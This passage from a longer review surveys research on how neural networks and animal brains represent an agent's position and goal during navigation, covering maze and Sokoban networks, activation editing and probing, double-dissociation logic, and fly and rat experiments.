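In a follow-up study, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited the network's record of the maze. They trained two networks of about 19 million parameters, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The networks differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the input text. Stan learns a separate vector for each position. Terry uses rotary encoding, which takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its position.

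In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gather information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. Spies and colleagues examined the activity there with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activity vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained decision trees to find the features that indicated a particular connection. Terry had a single feature for each connection, while Stan had one specific to the connection and another that appeared at semicolons generally. This may be why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed. A probe finds one direction for the whole connection, so moving the activity along it would also disturb the general feature.

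To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature to a high value at every semicolon. In one example, Terry then took a route through a wall. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. Across 200 mazes for each connection, adding worked better than removing. In the convolutional maze policy, by contrast, subtracting the cheese vector changed behaviour and adding it did not.

The comparison between adding and removing connections depends on the results from Terry. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one always failed, but the removal test starts from a maze with one extra connection, and Stan can't solve mazes with more connections than it saw in training. That limit also makes the successful additions striking, because Stan could use an extra connection inserted into its activations but not one written in the text. In Terry, removal may be harder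 because the edit changes only the activations at the semicolons. The names of the two connected cells remain in the text, where later layers could still use them.

These experiments show that the networks use an internal map to choose their routes, which is evidence that they don't steer by a goal vector alone. But Spies and colleagues edited only features that represent the maze's layout. They did not isolate a feature for the target or change the target position represented inside the network.

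### Copying the target and searching backward

The clearest evidence about how a transformer uses its target comes from a simpler kind of maze. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer network to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. Each path ran from the root to the goal, which was a leaf (a node with no branches below it). The network solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

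The network's first attention layer copies the goal to the current end of the path, where the network predicts its next move. A linear probe at this position could hardly identify the goal before that layer, but its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose from 0.03 to 1.00 after it.

The next five layers work backward from the goal. Suppose the route from node 1 to the goal is 1, 4, 7, 9:

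1. The first layer copies the goal, 9, to the current end of the path.
2. The second layer finds the connection that leads to 9 and copies its other end, 7.
3. The third layer finds the connection that leads to 7 and copies 4.
4. Since 4 is directly below the current node, it is the correct next move.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing a head's output with its output from a different tree, chosen so that the head should have copied the same node in both if the account was right. The network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because the swap would have disrupted the prediction if the head's output had carried anything else important.

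For longer paths, the network runs similar searches from other nodes at the same time and stores the results at tokens it no longer needs. Disturbing those tokens had no effect on paths of up to four steps and a significant effect on paths longer than five. As a fallback, the network also favours nodes below the current one that are not leaves. The detailed analysis covers only trees whose connections are listed from the leaves up, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.

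A probe for path distance would probably succeed on this network, but only because the activity contains a list of the nodes still to visit. The search adds one node to this list at each step and stops when it reaches the current node. No part of this process subtracts a position from the goal.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a different search in small networks trained on graphs with one-way connections. For every node, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer can merge two of these sets, so each extra layer can let the search cover up to twice as many steps. In principle, the search can also run backward, by storing the nodes that lead to each node. The researchers traced this algorithm in trained networks and did not find it in an untrained one.

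If the search runs forward, the network doesn't need the target until the end, when it has to find a neighbouring node whose set contains the target. This lookup doesn't require the distance to the target. The networks had increasing difficulty learning the task as graphs grew larger, and adding parameters didn't help.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) is a theoretical study of a one-layer transformer trained to write out the route from the goal to the root. At each step the model attends to the node above the current one, so it searches backward one output step at a time rather than layer by layer. A two-stage version produces the route from root to goal.

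*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) comes closer to a distance signal. It includes a network in which one attention head marks a neighbouring node v exactly when

dist(v, g) ≤ r,

where g is the goal and r is a fixed number of steps. If r is 4, the head marks neighbours that are three or four steps from the goal but not one that is five steps away. Other heads identify which nodes are neighbours and which ones the search has already visited. The head's output depends on path distance and helps to choose the move, but it comes from information about which nodes lead to the goal, with no subtraction of coordinates. It is also part of a theoretical construction, so it doesn't show that the maze networks contain such a head.

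### Holding a direction or a distance

The best evidence for a goal direction in a transformer comes from Fang and Rajan's network, described earlier. By the second layer, separate linear probes could locate the agent in open 5 by 5 grids to within one square and decode the angle from the agent to the goal.

Fang and Rajan then prevented the network from attending to parts of its record of earlier exploration. Its choices got worse when the second layer could not attend to entries near the agent or the goal. Blocking attention to entries from the middle of the route did little harm in any layer. They propose that the second layer compares the coordinates of agent and goal to get the angle from agent to goal, and the network then picks an action in that direction.

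This is close to what a comparator would do. A lookup table is less likely here than in most agents because the test goals were in squares that never held the goal during training, so the network had not been trained on those pairs of place and goal. However, only two squares were set aside for testing, and a network might interpolate from nearby ones. The attention experiment shows that the second layer depends on information from around the agent and the goal, but not that the layer subtracts one position from the other. Fang and Rajan did not edit either position or the decoded angle.

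When trained on branching mazes, the same architecture used a different method. It marked the entries in its record that lay on the route between the root and the reward, apparently working outward from the reward. To choose a move, it checked whether any marked entry involved its current location. If none did, it moved up towards the root, which is correct at all but six of the 127 locations. Its choices did not change when its last layer could attend only to entries about its current location. By that stage it no longer had to attend to the goal, because the marks already contained the necessary information.

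A network can also represent the distance to a target without its direction. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that transformers trained to find shortest paths rely on distances between learned vectors for the graph's connections. According to the paper, Khona and colleagues had earlier found a similar method that uses vectors for the nodes. A network that represents a graph this way can move to whichever neighbour is closest to the target. It needs no goal vector, like an agent that steps onto the tile with the highest value. Researchers have also decoded path distance from a pretrained language model, with an average error of about three steps, but that distance could equally come from a record of the route.

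The evidence therefore suggests that transformers search backward from the goal in trees, where direction helps little, and use a goal direction in small open grids. Most of the text mazes of Ivanitskiy and Spies have no loops, which makes them more like trees, so a search seems more likely there than a goal vector. Neither study traced the full mechanism.

### Subgoals that nobody labelled

A sequence model can also represent a goal that is not stated in its input. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on recordings of expert agents. The agents moved around a 7 by 7 grid with eight coloured cells and made six visits to these cells in a set order, sometimes returning to the same ones. The transformer learned to predict each agent's next action from the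 agent's observations so far. The tasks were built from four subgoals, each a pair of particular colours to visit in order, but the recordings contained no labels for tasks or subgoals.

Linear probes nevertheless identified the current subgoal with an accuracy that rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% from roughly the middle of the network. Guessing would give 25% if the four subgoals were equally common. Decoding improved as the agent moved and its destination became clearer, so some errors probably come from moments when the subgoal was still ambiguous. The probes identify which colours the agent is heading for, but not their location or distance.

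Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and trained a small controller for each subgoal. The controller changes the activity e at one layer by adding a linear function of it:

e ← e + U·e.

When they switched these controllers on in the right order, the network completed 12-visit tasks with a high success rate, even though it had never seen those visit orders. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the subgoal could still be decoded from later layers. As in the vision network that counted objects, the best place to change a quantity was not necessarily where it was easiest to decode.

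The result shows that the later layers can turn a subgoal specified by a controller into suitable moves from different starting points and in different layouts. It doesn't show that the network normally relies on the activity the probes read, because the researchers trained the controllers to produce this behaviour.

In a further experiment, a second network learned, without subgoal labels, a set of codes for controlling a sequence model trained on a simulated four-legged robot. Inserting the code for one colour partway through a run raised the success rate for reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that had never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes influenced where the robot went, but most attempts still failed.

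The robot experiment provides little evidence about internal subtraction, because the robot's observations include the position of every coloured cell relative to its body. The simulator has already computed the displacements, so an inserted code only has to select one. In the grid, the network receives the positions of the agent and the coloured cells separately, which makes the grid a better place to look for a comparator. Kobayashi and colleagues did not probe for displacement there.

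*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied the agent's current position, the other quantity a comparator needs. The transformer received an instruction such as "go to the yellow key", the initial layout of a room and the actions taken so far. It did not see the room again as the agent moved, although half of its training examples also included the layout just before the agent finished. A probe with a hidden layer identified the agent's location with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 10.2% on an untrained network, so the transformer had evidently learned to track the agent from its actions.

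The instruction helped, even though it does not include the agent's location. Without instructions in training, accuracy for location fell to 88.1%. The score for the colours of objects fell much further, from 67.4 to 21.4 out of 100. Recording colours helps a network find the yellow key, so the goal affects what the network represents about the room. However, assuming that the room had not changed scored 80.1 for colours, better than the probe. Yun and colleagues did not decode the direction or distance to the named object, and they did not edit the network's activity.

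### Is the target token a reference signal?

The target token acts partly as a reference signal. It specifies where the path should end and stays the same while the path grows, and the output changes with it. The goal code in the grid-cell agent has the same role, and the designers supplied both signals. The controllers of Kobayashi and colleagues also act as references, since switching one on sets a destination while the network determines the route.

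The target token would be a reference in the full sense only if the network compared the current cell with it and acted on the difference. Brinkmann and colleagues' backward search uses both the goal and the current node, but it produces the next node on a route and has no output that shrinks to zero as the path approaches the goal. The decision to stop is more like a comparison, because the network has to detect that the current cell and the target are the same. But a signal that only distinguishes "same" from "different" can't be used to choose a direction.

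The larger network of Ivanitskiy and colleagues may correct some of its errors. In at least 15% of the mazes with forks, its path crossed a wall and still ended at the target. It left the correct path, kept to open cells and recovered in no more than 1.6% of them. An agent that steered by a goal vector and ignored walls might produce this pattern, but so might a network that failed to find the route and simply output the target. The published rates can't distinguish these explanations.

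It is also uncertain whether the maze networks read the target again at every step. The goal could be decoded along the path in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, so that network seems to retrieve it repeatedly. A maze network could instead work out the whole route at the start, store it and follow it. To find out, researchers could let the network write half a path, then replace the stored activity at the target's token with activity for a different cell, leaving the earlier path tokens unchanged. The rest of the path should turn towards the new cell if the network still reads the target, or continue to the old one if it follows a stored route.

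## Separating where the agent is from where it is going

Researchers have redirected several agents by changing their internal goal. This shows that the goal signal affects behaviour, but a comparator also needs a signal for the agent's own position. To find out whether a network keeps the two signals separate, researchers have to disturb each one alone and check whether the other stays intact. Neuropsychologists developed the logic of this test by studying people with brain injuries.

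### Why a single dissociation is weak

Suppose a patient with damage to one brain region can no longer distinguish objects by sight but can still do so by touch. The region might be specialised for vision, or it might serve both senses, with visual discrimination being easier to disrupt. Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation* that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber therefore asked in 1955 for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the opposite pattern. Teuber called such a pair of results a double dissociation.

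Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, note that many people can walk but barely run, while presumably nobody can run but not walk, because running demands more of the same body. Running and throwing, however, dissociate in both directions, because a broken leg prevents only running and a broken arm prevents only throwing.

Two patients show what the second result adds. After brain surgery, HM could no longer form new long-term memories but could still repeat six digits. This fitted a model in which every long-term memory first passes through short-term memory. Then researchers tested KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned pairs of words normally. That model could not explain KF, so researchers turned to models with a separate route into long-term memory.

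Opposite patterns in two patients can be misleading, because they can come from different amounts of damage to a single system. Suppose one system performs tasks A and B. Mild damage reduces one patient's scores to 90 on A and 60 on B, while severe damage reduces another patient's scores to 10 on A and 30 on B. The first patient is better at A and the second is better at B. Davies describes a stricter requirement from the psychologist Tim Shallice, which is to compare the patients with each other on each task. The severely injured patient is worse at both tasks, so the results do not show a double dissociation.

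Results that meet the stricter requirement can still suggest the wrong components. Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple electronic circuit that could either repeat each incoming letter or hold on to one letter. Both tasks use the same two parts, one that lets the input through and one that stores it. Sixteen lesions abolished both tasks, but nine abolished only holding and five abolished only repeating, which wrongly suggests that each task has its own component. Davies therefore treats a double dissociation as evidence that can favour one theory over another but not prove it.

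### Disturbing one signal at a time

An agent needs signals for both its own position and its goal, so damage to either can make it miss the goal. A lower success rate therefore can't show which signal was damaged. Researchers need to measure each one separately, for example by decoding the agent's position and its goal. They should also set the signals to specific wrong values instead of silencing them, because a specific wrong value lets them predict where the agent will stop.

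The comparator from the earlier example is at (2, 1) on an open floor, with its goal at (5, 5). A researcher could shift its position code two units east, to (4, 1), or shift its goal code two units west, to (3, 5). Either change makes the error (1, 4), so the agent sets off 14 degrees east of north instead of 37.

The agent's path after a shift depends on what it senses. Suppose the researcher shifts the position code only once, and sensory input halves the remaining error at every step. With steps of one unit, the agent's headings are 14, 30, 39, 45 and 50 degrees east of north, so it curves back and reaches the goal. If the researcher instead shifts the code for a remembered goal, and nothing the agent sees on the way reveals the error, the agent walks straight to (3, 5) and stops.

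If the researcher keeps the position code two units too far east throughout, the agent also stops at (3, 5). The stopping place then can't distinguish a shifted position code from a shifted goal code, but the decoded signals can:

| Disturbance | Decoded position on stopping | Decoded goal | Actual stopping place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Position code shifted once, then corrected by the senses | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
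| Position code kept two units too far east | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Goal code shifted two units west | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |

Holding the position code too far east makes the decoded position wrong but leaves the decoded goal correct, while shifting the goal code makes only the decoded goal wrong. Researchers should decode both at later layers or time steps than the ones they edit, because a probe at the edited site will recover whatever they put there.

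This double dissociation would show that the network keeps separate records of place and goal, but not that it subtracts one from the other, since a lookup table with separate inputs for each would give the same results. Researchers would still need the shift test to test for subtraction.

### The fly's compass and its goal

The most complete example comes from the fruit fly. In experiments, a tethered fly walks on an air-cushioned ball, and a bright bar on the surrounding screen moves as the fly turns, like a distant landmark. Flies often keep to one arbitrary direction relative to the bar for hundreds of body lengths. A group of neurons called EPG cells acts as a compass, with a patch of activity, or "bump", that moves around the group as the fly turns.

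In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024), Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues identified another group of cells, the FC2 cells, whose bump marks the direction the fly is trying to walk. When they suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, the EPG bump moved by about the same amount, while the FC2 bump stayed in place on average. They analysed only trials in which the fly clearly turned back to its earlier direction, because in other trials its goal might have changed. Moving the bar separates the two signals, but the fly sees the change, which could affect other cells too.

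They then changed the goal signal directly by using a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two sites, chosen so that the goal directions should differ by about 180 degrees. The flies settled on headings that differed by 166 degrees on average. Control flies, whose FC2 cells did not respond to the laser, showed no such consistent switch.

Other experiments changed the compass's heading signal. According to Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, Jonathan Green and colleagues rotated the EPG bump by stimulating the cells, and the flies slowed down and turned by a corresponding angle. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) shifted the bump by stimulating cells that pass the fly's turning speed to the compass. The flies typically turned in the direction that would bring the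 bump back by the shortest route, and the bump returned to its starting position in 40% of trials. A comparator should produce these turns, because a false heading creates an error even when the fly is already on course.

These experiments disturbed the two signals in different flies. The goal experiment did not record the compass, and the compass experiments did not record the FC2 cells, so the evidence that each disturbance spared the other signal is weaker than the evidence for how each signal affects behaviour.

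Both signals reach the PFL3 cells, some of which steer the fly left and others right. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the firing rate of each cell as

f(cos(H − H₀) + d·cos(G − G₀)),

where H is the heading, G is the goal direction, H₀ and G₀ are the cell's preferred directions, and d is the relative strength of the goal input. The function f is a curve based on recordings from real cells. The left-steering and right-steering groups receive copies of the heading signal with opposite shifts, of 67.5 degrees each in the model of Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*.

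The calculation is easiest to follow if f simply squares its input. With s for the shift and angles measured clockwise, the total activity of each group is then, apart from constants,

right = cos(G − H − s), left = cos(G − H + s),

right − left = 2 sin s · sin(G − H).

The turning command therefore depends only on the difference between goal and heading. If the goal is 30 degrees to the fly's right, the command to turn right is at half its maximum strength. If the fly faces the goal, the command is zero. Rotating the heading signal 10 degrees to the right has the same effect as rotating the goal signal 10 degrees to the left, as the shift test requires.

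The command is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, which is where it most needs to turn. Westeinde and colleagues found that a related group, the PFL2 cells, is most active there. Stimulating these cells made flies turn in an unpredictable direction and step backwards if they had been walking forwards. The PFL2 cells seem to get the fly to turn when it faces away from its goal, while the PFL3 cells determine which way it turns. However, Westeinde and colleagues inferred each fly's goal from the direction in which it usually walked, and did not record a goal signal.

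Experiments on the PFL3 cells support the model. When Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated these cells on one side, the flies turned to that side in 92% of trials. The team also trained flies to remember six wind directions. Silencing about 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells reduced the number of directions a fly could hold by 0.55 to 1.33 on average, roughly as the model predicts.

Flies with silenced EPG cells could still turn into the wind while it blew, but they did not return to that direction after it stopped. This is a single dissociation, so holding a remembered direction may just be harder than following the wind. Or the flies may never have formed the memory. The stimulation experiments are stronger evidence because each one tested a prediction of a specific turn.

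The fly circuit closely resembles the comparator described earlier, but it compares only directions, and the flies never had to work out how far to walk. *Drosophila* can also keep a goal direction for much longer than a single journey. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* tested this by rotating the flies' virtual surroundings by 90 degrees every hour.

### A goal code in the rat

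Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, disturbed the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the rat brain involved in choosing between options. The rats alternated between two of ten water wells on a two-metre track, and the pair of wells changed after at least six correct choices in a row. Around the time a rat set off, the well decoded from activity in this region switched from the one where the rat was standing to the one it would visit next, and it stayed mostly the same for the whole run. When a rat went to the wrong well, the activity at the start of the run already predicted that well.

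Basu and colleagues then disrupted this activity with pulses of laser light that made the neurons fire. Six seconds of pulses at the start of a run caused more errors than the same pulses delivered when the rat began to lick at a well. The rats had largely recovered by the next trial, so they had not simply forgotten the goals. In a Neuroscience News article, Basu recalls a rat that walked past the correct well to a wrong one.

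The timing suggests that the region helps to set the destination. But the pulses did not create a particular goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a rat goes to whichever goal the region encodes. It also didn't test whether the rat still registered its own position, and a rat that had lost track of where it was could also have walked past the right well.

### Which half of the test each agent has had

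In the clearest case among artificial agents, researchers changed a taxi-route transformer's internal representation of its position while the goal stayed fixed. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), they chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the taxi's destination but required different moves. When the taxi reached X, they subtracted the activity pattern for X at one layer and added the pattern for T. In up to 93% of 200 scenes, the network's next move was one that led from T to the destination.

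This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal position to choose a move, but the test covers only a single move. A network that had memorised the connections between neighbouring intersections would also pass the test, and the experiment doesn't show where the taxi would stop after a longer journey.

Experiments on the goal are more common. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an agent with two recurrent networks, only one of which represents the current goal. When the researchers ablated that network, the agent ignored its instructions and went to the more frequent of its two goals. It could still find its way, so the ablation affected its choice of goal more than its navigation. But going to the usual goal may simply be easier than following instructions, which is the standard weakness of a single dissociation.

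*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried both halves of the test on pairs of runs. The model had chosen a correct action in each run, and no action was correct in both runs of a pair. As reported earlier, patching one layer never changed the action. The action also stayed the same in all 144 runs of a control experiment where it should have, but this doesn't show that the patches worked, because a patch with no effect would give the same result. The model may also have recovered the original positions from other layers or from the text.

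The scorecard includes the experiments described in earlier sections:

| Agent | Own position disturbed | Goal disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-cell agent | None known | Yes: it went to the fake goal |
| Convolutional maze policy | None known | Yes: edits to the cheese channels redirected the mouse |
| Sequence model with inserted subgoals | None known | Yes: it pursued the inserted subgoals |
| Agent with two recurrent networks | None known | Yes: it went to its usual goal |
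| Blind PointGoal agents | Sensor only: one specially trained agent navigated with its readings set to zero | None known |
| Sighted PointGoal agent | Partly: the silenced units included target-distance units | Partly: silencing target-distance units badly damaged performance |
| Transformer in open grids | Partly: blocking attention to entries near the agent worsened its choices | Partly: blocking attention to entries near the goal worsened its choices |
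| Taxi-route transformer | Yes: its next move usually fitted the new position | None known |
| Language-model agent | Attempted: no change in action | Attempted: no change in action |

None of these agents has passed the full test. The transformer in open grids comes closest. Researchers blocked the entries near the agent and those near the goal, but measured only how each change affected the transformer's choice of action. They would also need to check whether the decoded goal stayed intact when they blocked the entries near the agent, and whether the decoded position did when they blocked those near the goal.

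### When the signals are hard to separate

The same units may encode both the agent's position and its goal. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent in which decoders predicted both from the same 256 memory units, although the decoding was noisy. The rat neurons raise a similar problem, because they represent the current well while the rat is standing at it and the next well during the run. In the sighted PointGoal agent of Dwivedi and colleagues, some of the 20 units most relevant to self-location were also relevant to target distance.

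Even when the same units encode both the agent's position and its goal, researchers can change one signal without changing the other if they know which pattern of activity corresponds to each. Suppose the activity of one unit is p + g and that of another is p − g, where p is the agent's position along a corridor and g is the goal's. Silencing either unit damages both signals. But adding 2 to both units raises only p, by 2, while adding 2 to the first and subtracting 2 from the second raises only g, also by 2.

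That pattern may depend on how the agent receives its input. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, trained linear models to predict the positions of agent and goal from the activations of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. These linear models performed much worse when the test prompts described the grid in a different format from the training prompts. An edit based on one format may therefore fail in another, even if the language model tracks position in both.

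The problem is harder when a network stores only the goal vector, v = g − p, as a PointGoal agent could by updating the vector it received at the start. Researchers would then have no separate position or goal to edit, and any change to v could represent a change in either. Adding (−2, 0) to v in the example above gives (1, 4), the same result as moving the encoded position east or the goal west. The network could still correct its course by subtraction, so failing to find a double dissociation doesn't rule out a comparator. If the network computed v from separate signals, researchers could look for them at an earlier layer.

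Disturbances can also push activity outside its normal range. In the taxi-route transformer, adding the pattern for T and subtracting the pattern for X, both at normal strength, gave a success rate of 76.5%. Tripling the strength of the subtraction reduced the rate to 49%. In the fly, Mussells Pires and colleagues measured the activity of the PFL3 cells while stimulating them, so they could adjust the stimulation to reach the level they wanted.

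In artificial agents, patching in activity recorded at real places reduces this risk, but even a real pattern may create an unfamiliar combination, such as the position code for one room with the camera image of another. We learn little if the agent then wanders about, but if it walks to the wrong place we predicted from the edit, general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

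## Whether a readable goal direction drives the agent's heading

The heading command is the output that sets which way the agent turns or moves next. A goal direction drives this command if changing the direction changes the heading by the predicted amount and blocking it removes the goal's influence on the heading. An agent that has lost only that influence should wander, but still move normally and avoid walls. If it freezes or walks into things, the blocking also damaged something else.

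### Causes, copies and choices already made

A probe can read the goal's direction from activity that doesn't drive the agent's heading. Suppose a network computes that the goal is 37 degrees to the right and sends the result to both the policy and the value head. A probe will find the same angle on both paths, but editing the copy sent to the value head won't change the agent's turn.

A probe may also pick up an action that the network has already selected. In an open room, an agent whose goal is 37 degrees to the right turns 37 degrees to the right, so the selected turn and the goal direction are the same angle. Editing the selected action reliably changes the heading because that signal lies just before the output, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited signal represented the goal direction.

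Walls make it possible to tell a goal direction from a chosen action. On the walled floor described earlier, the goal lies 53 degrees north of east but the shortest route starts due east, so a goal direction should read 53 degrees and a chosen action 0 degrees. Edits should also help distinguish them, because overwriting a chosen action changes one step, while holding the goal direction at a false value should bend the whole route as the agent continues to avoid walls.

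### A language model that navigates text grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of the whole grid, reasoned in writing, then named a move. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes.

The researchers recorded the model's activity at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and again just after it. Their probe predicted what a square contained from this activity and the square's coordinates. A non-linear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. Its best result was 75.7%, on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for the linear probe. The non-linear probe correctly labelled the goal's square in 83% to 99% of cases, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal,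 which is consistent with the average error of under two squares reported earlier.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that the model sometimes acts sensibly on a slightly wrong picture of the grid.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the real grid predicted the moves better than the decoded map did. Across the five grid sizes, an average of 86.9% of moves were optimal in the real grid. Of the moves that were not optimal on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were optimal in the real grid, depending on grid size. If the model acted on exactly the decoded map, that map should predict the moves at least as well as the real grid does, though the probe probably adds errors of its own.

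Some wrong moves will also fit the decoded map by chance. In a maze, usually only one of the four moves is optimal, so a map with an unrelated goal would match roughly a quarter of the model's errors. The decoded maps did only moderately better in the densest mazes, matching 37.4% of errors. In nearly open grids, where two moves are often optimal, they matched 88.4%, though the model made few errors there. Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from other grids would give a proper baseline.

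Errors may also have causes other than a faulty map. When the researchers added a useless key to the grid, 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards it.

Other probes predicted the number of moves left to the goal with an R² of 0.36 to 0.47 and an average error of about three moves. In these grids the value of a position depends on its distance from the goal, so the probes can't distinguish value from distance.

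The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, and the goal became harder to locate. But a probe for the next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Probes decoded sequences of five or more moves better from the activity before reasoning. After reasoning, the activity seems to reflect the chosen action more than the goal. The researchers also note that the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, which is why they don't measure uncertainty by its output probabilities.

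### Why patching one layer had no effect

None of the 456 single-layer patches described earlier changed the action. The patches covered layers 7, 15 and 23, at the grid tokens and the formatting tokens. Some had little chance of working, because GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers and a change to the grid tokens at layer 23 has at most one more layer in which to influence the action.

Patching all layers at once always changed the action, but this doesn't show that a goal signal between the map and the answer drives the choice. Patching the grid's tokens in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different map, and patching every layer at the token just before the action copies the other run's finished answer.

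According to the main text, all-layer patches worked only at those two kinds of token. That would exclude the formatting tokens before the reasoning, where the probe found the goal. But according to the appendix, all-layer patches always worked.

The failure of single-layer patches has at least three possible explanations. The goal may be encoded across several layers, so that each layer has only part of the effect on the action. The network may also hold redundant copies of the goal, which would let it recover the original from places the patch didn't touch, such as the written reasoning if that was left unchanged. Or the probe may have found information that no later part of the network uses.

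Counting changed actions can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose the log-odds of "up" over "right" are 6, and a patch reduces them to 5. The model still goes up, so the patch counts as a failure even though it had an effect. Researchers could instead measure the log-odds while patching more and more layers. They could also use average activity to replace the goal information everywhere except at the probed tokens, then patch those tokens.

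| Explanation | Patching more and more layers | Patching the probed tokens after removing the goal elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed code | The preference shifts gradually | Part of the full shift |
| Redundant copies | Little happens until the patch covers the last copy | The action follows the patch |
| Unused readout | Patches at the probed tokens never matter | No shift |

The second test is more useful for interpreting the probe results because it could show whether the decoded map has any influence at all, which the present evidence doesn't settle. Conversely, the student robot steered well even though a linear probe couldn't decode the target's coordinates.

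### Planned moves in networks that play Sokoban

Intervention has worked much better in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies have three recurrent convolutional layers that run three times before each move, and their activity forms a grid that matches the squares of the board.

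In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the agent's internal activity at each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than the same probes trained on the raw board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes.

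The researchers then edited these plans in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. When they edited the planned path of a box, the agent pushed it along the long route in 56% to 81% of levels.

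Random patterns of similar size also worked, though much less often (about 30% of cases in most layers), so part of the effect may come from disturbing activity along the short route. But the agent's decoded plan also changed to match the new route, which suggests that the agent replanned rather than being pushed off course.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on difficult ordinary levels. They call a plan "causally represented" if a simple model can predict future actions from the network's activity and editing that activity changes those actions accordingly. The F1 score in the table below measures how well each probe predicts, from 0 to 100. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if it can produce any of several alternatives, excluding pushes that would obviously get a box stuck.

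| Predicted quantity | F1 score | Average success of edits | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next target is the closest of these to a navigation goal, and editing it rarely had any effect. Its probe was also the least accurate, so the edits may have missed the signal the network uses. But the probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, and edits made with it worked no better.

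In a later analysis, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found separate channels for target locations, for future moves ("path channels") and for the next action alone. Editing the next-action channels changed the agent's move in at least 99% of cases, compared with 88% for the channels that hold the paths of boxes and the agent. This difference is expected, because the next-action channels are active just before the output, when the choice has already been made.

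To test which channels store the plan, the researchers erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, by 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels, and by 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The path channels therefore causally affect behaviour, since editing them redirects the agent and blocking them makes it solve fewer levels.

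They contain a route plan, though, not a goal vector. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Negative activity at obstacles spreads back along a blocked path and erases its last few steps, so another path can form. The weights do encode the one-square displacement that each move produces. But the network doesn't need to compute the whole displacement from a box to its target, and that vector would be little help in a puzzle where the direct route often fails.

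### Rotating and removing a goal direction

For an agent that seems to have a goal direction, a stronger test than a simple redirection is to rotate the direction by a series of angles and plot the turns that result. Suppose two axes in the network's activity encode the goal's direction, and c is the pair of coordinates along them. The researcher replaces c with

c′ = R(δ)·c,

where R(δ) rotates the pair by an angle δ. The rotation keeps the signal's strength the same, so the edit is less likely to push the network into an unfamiliar state. If the agent's heading changes by k·δ, the slope k measures how strongly the decoded direction controls the heading.

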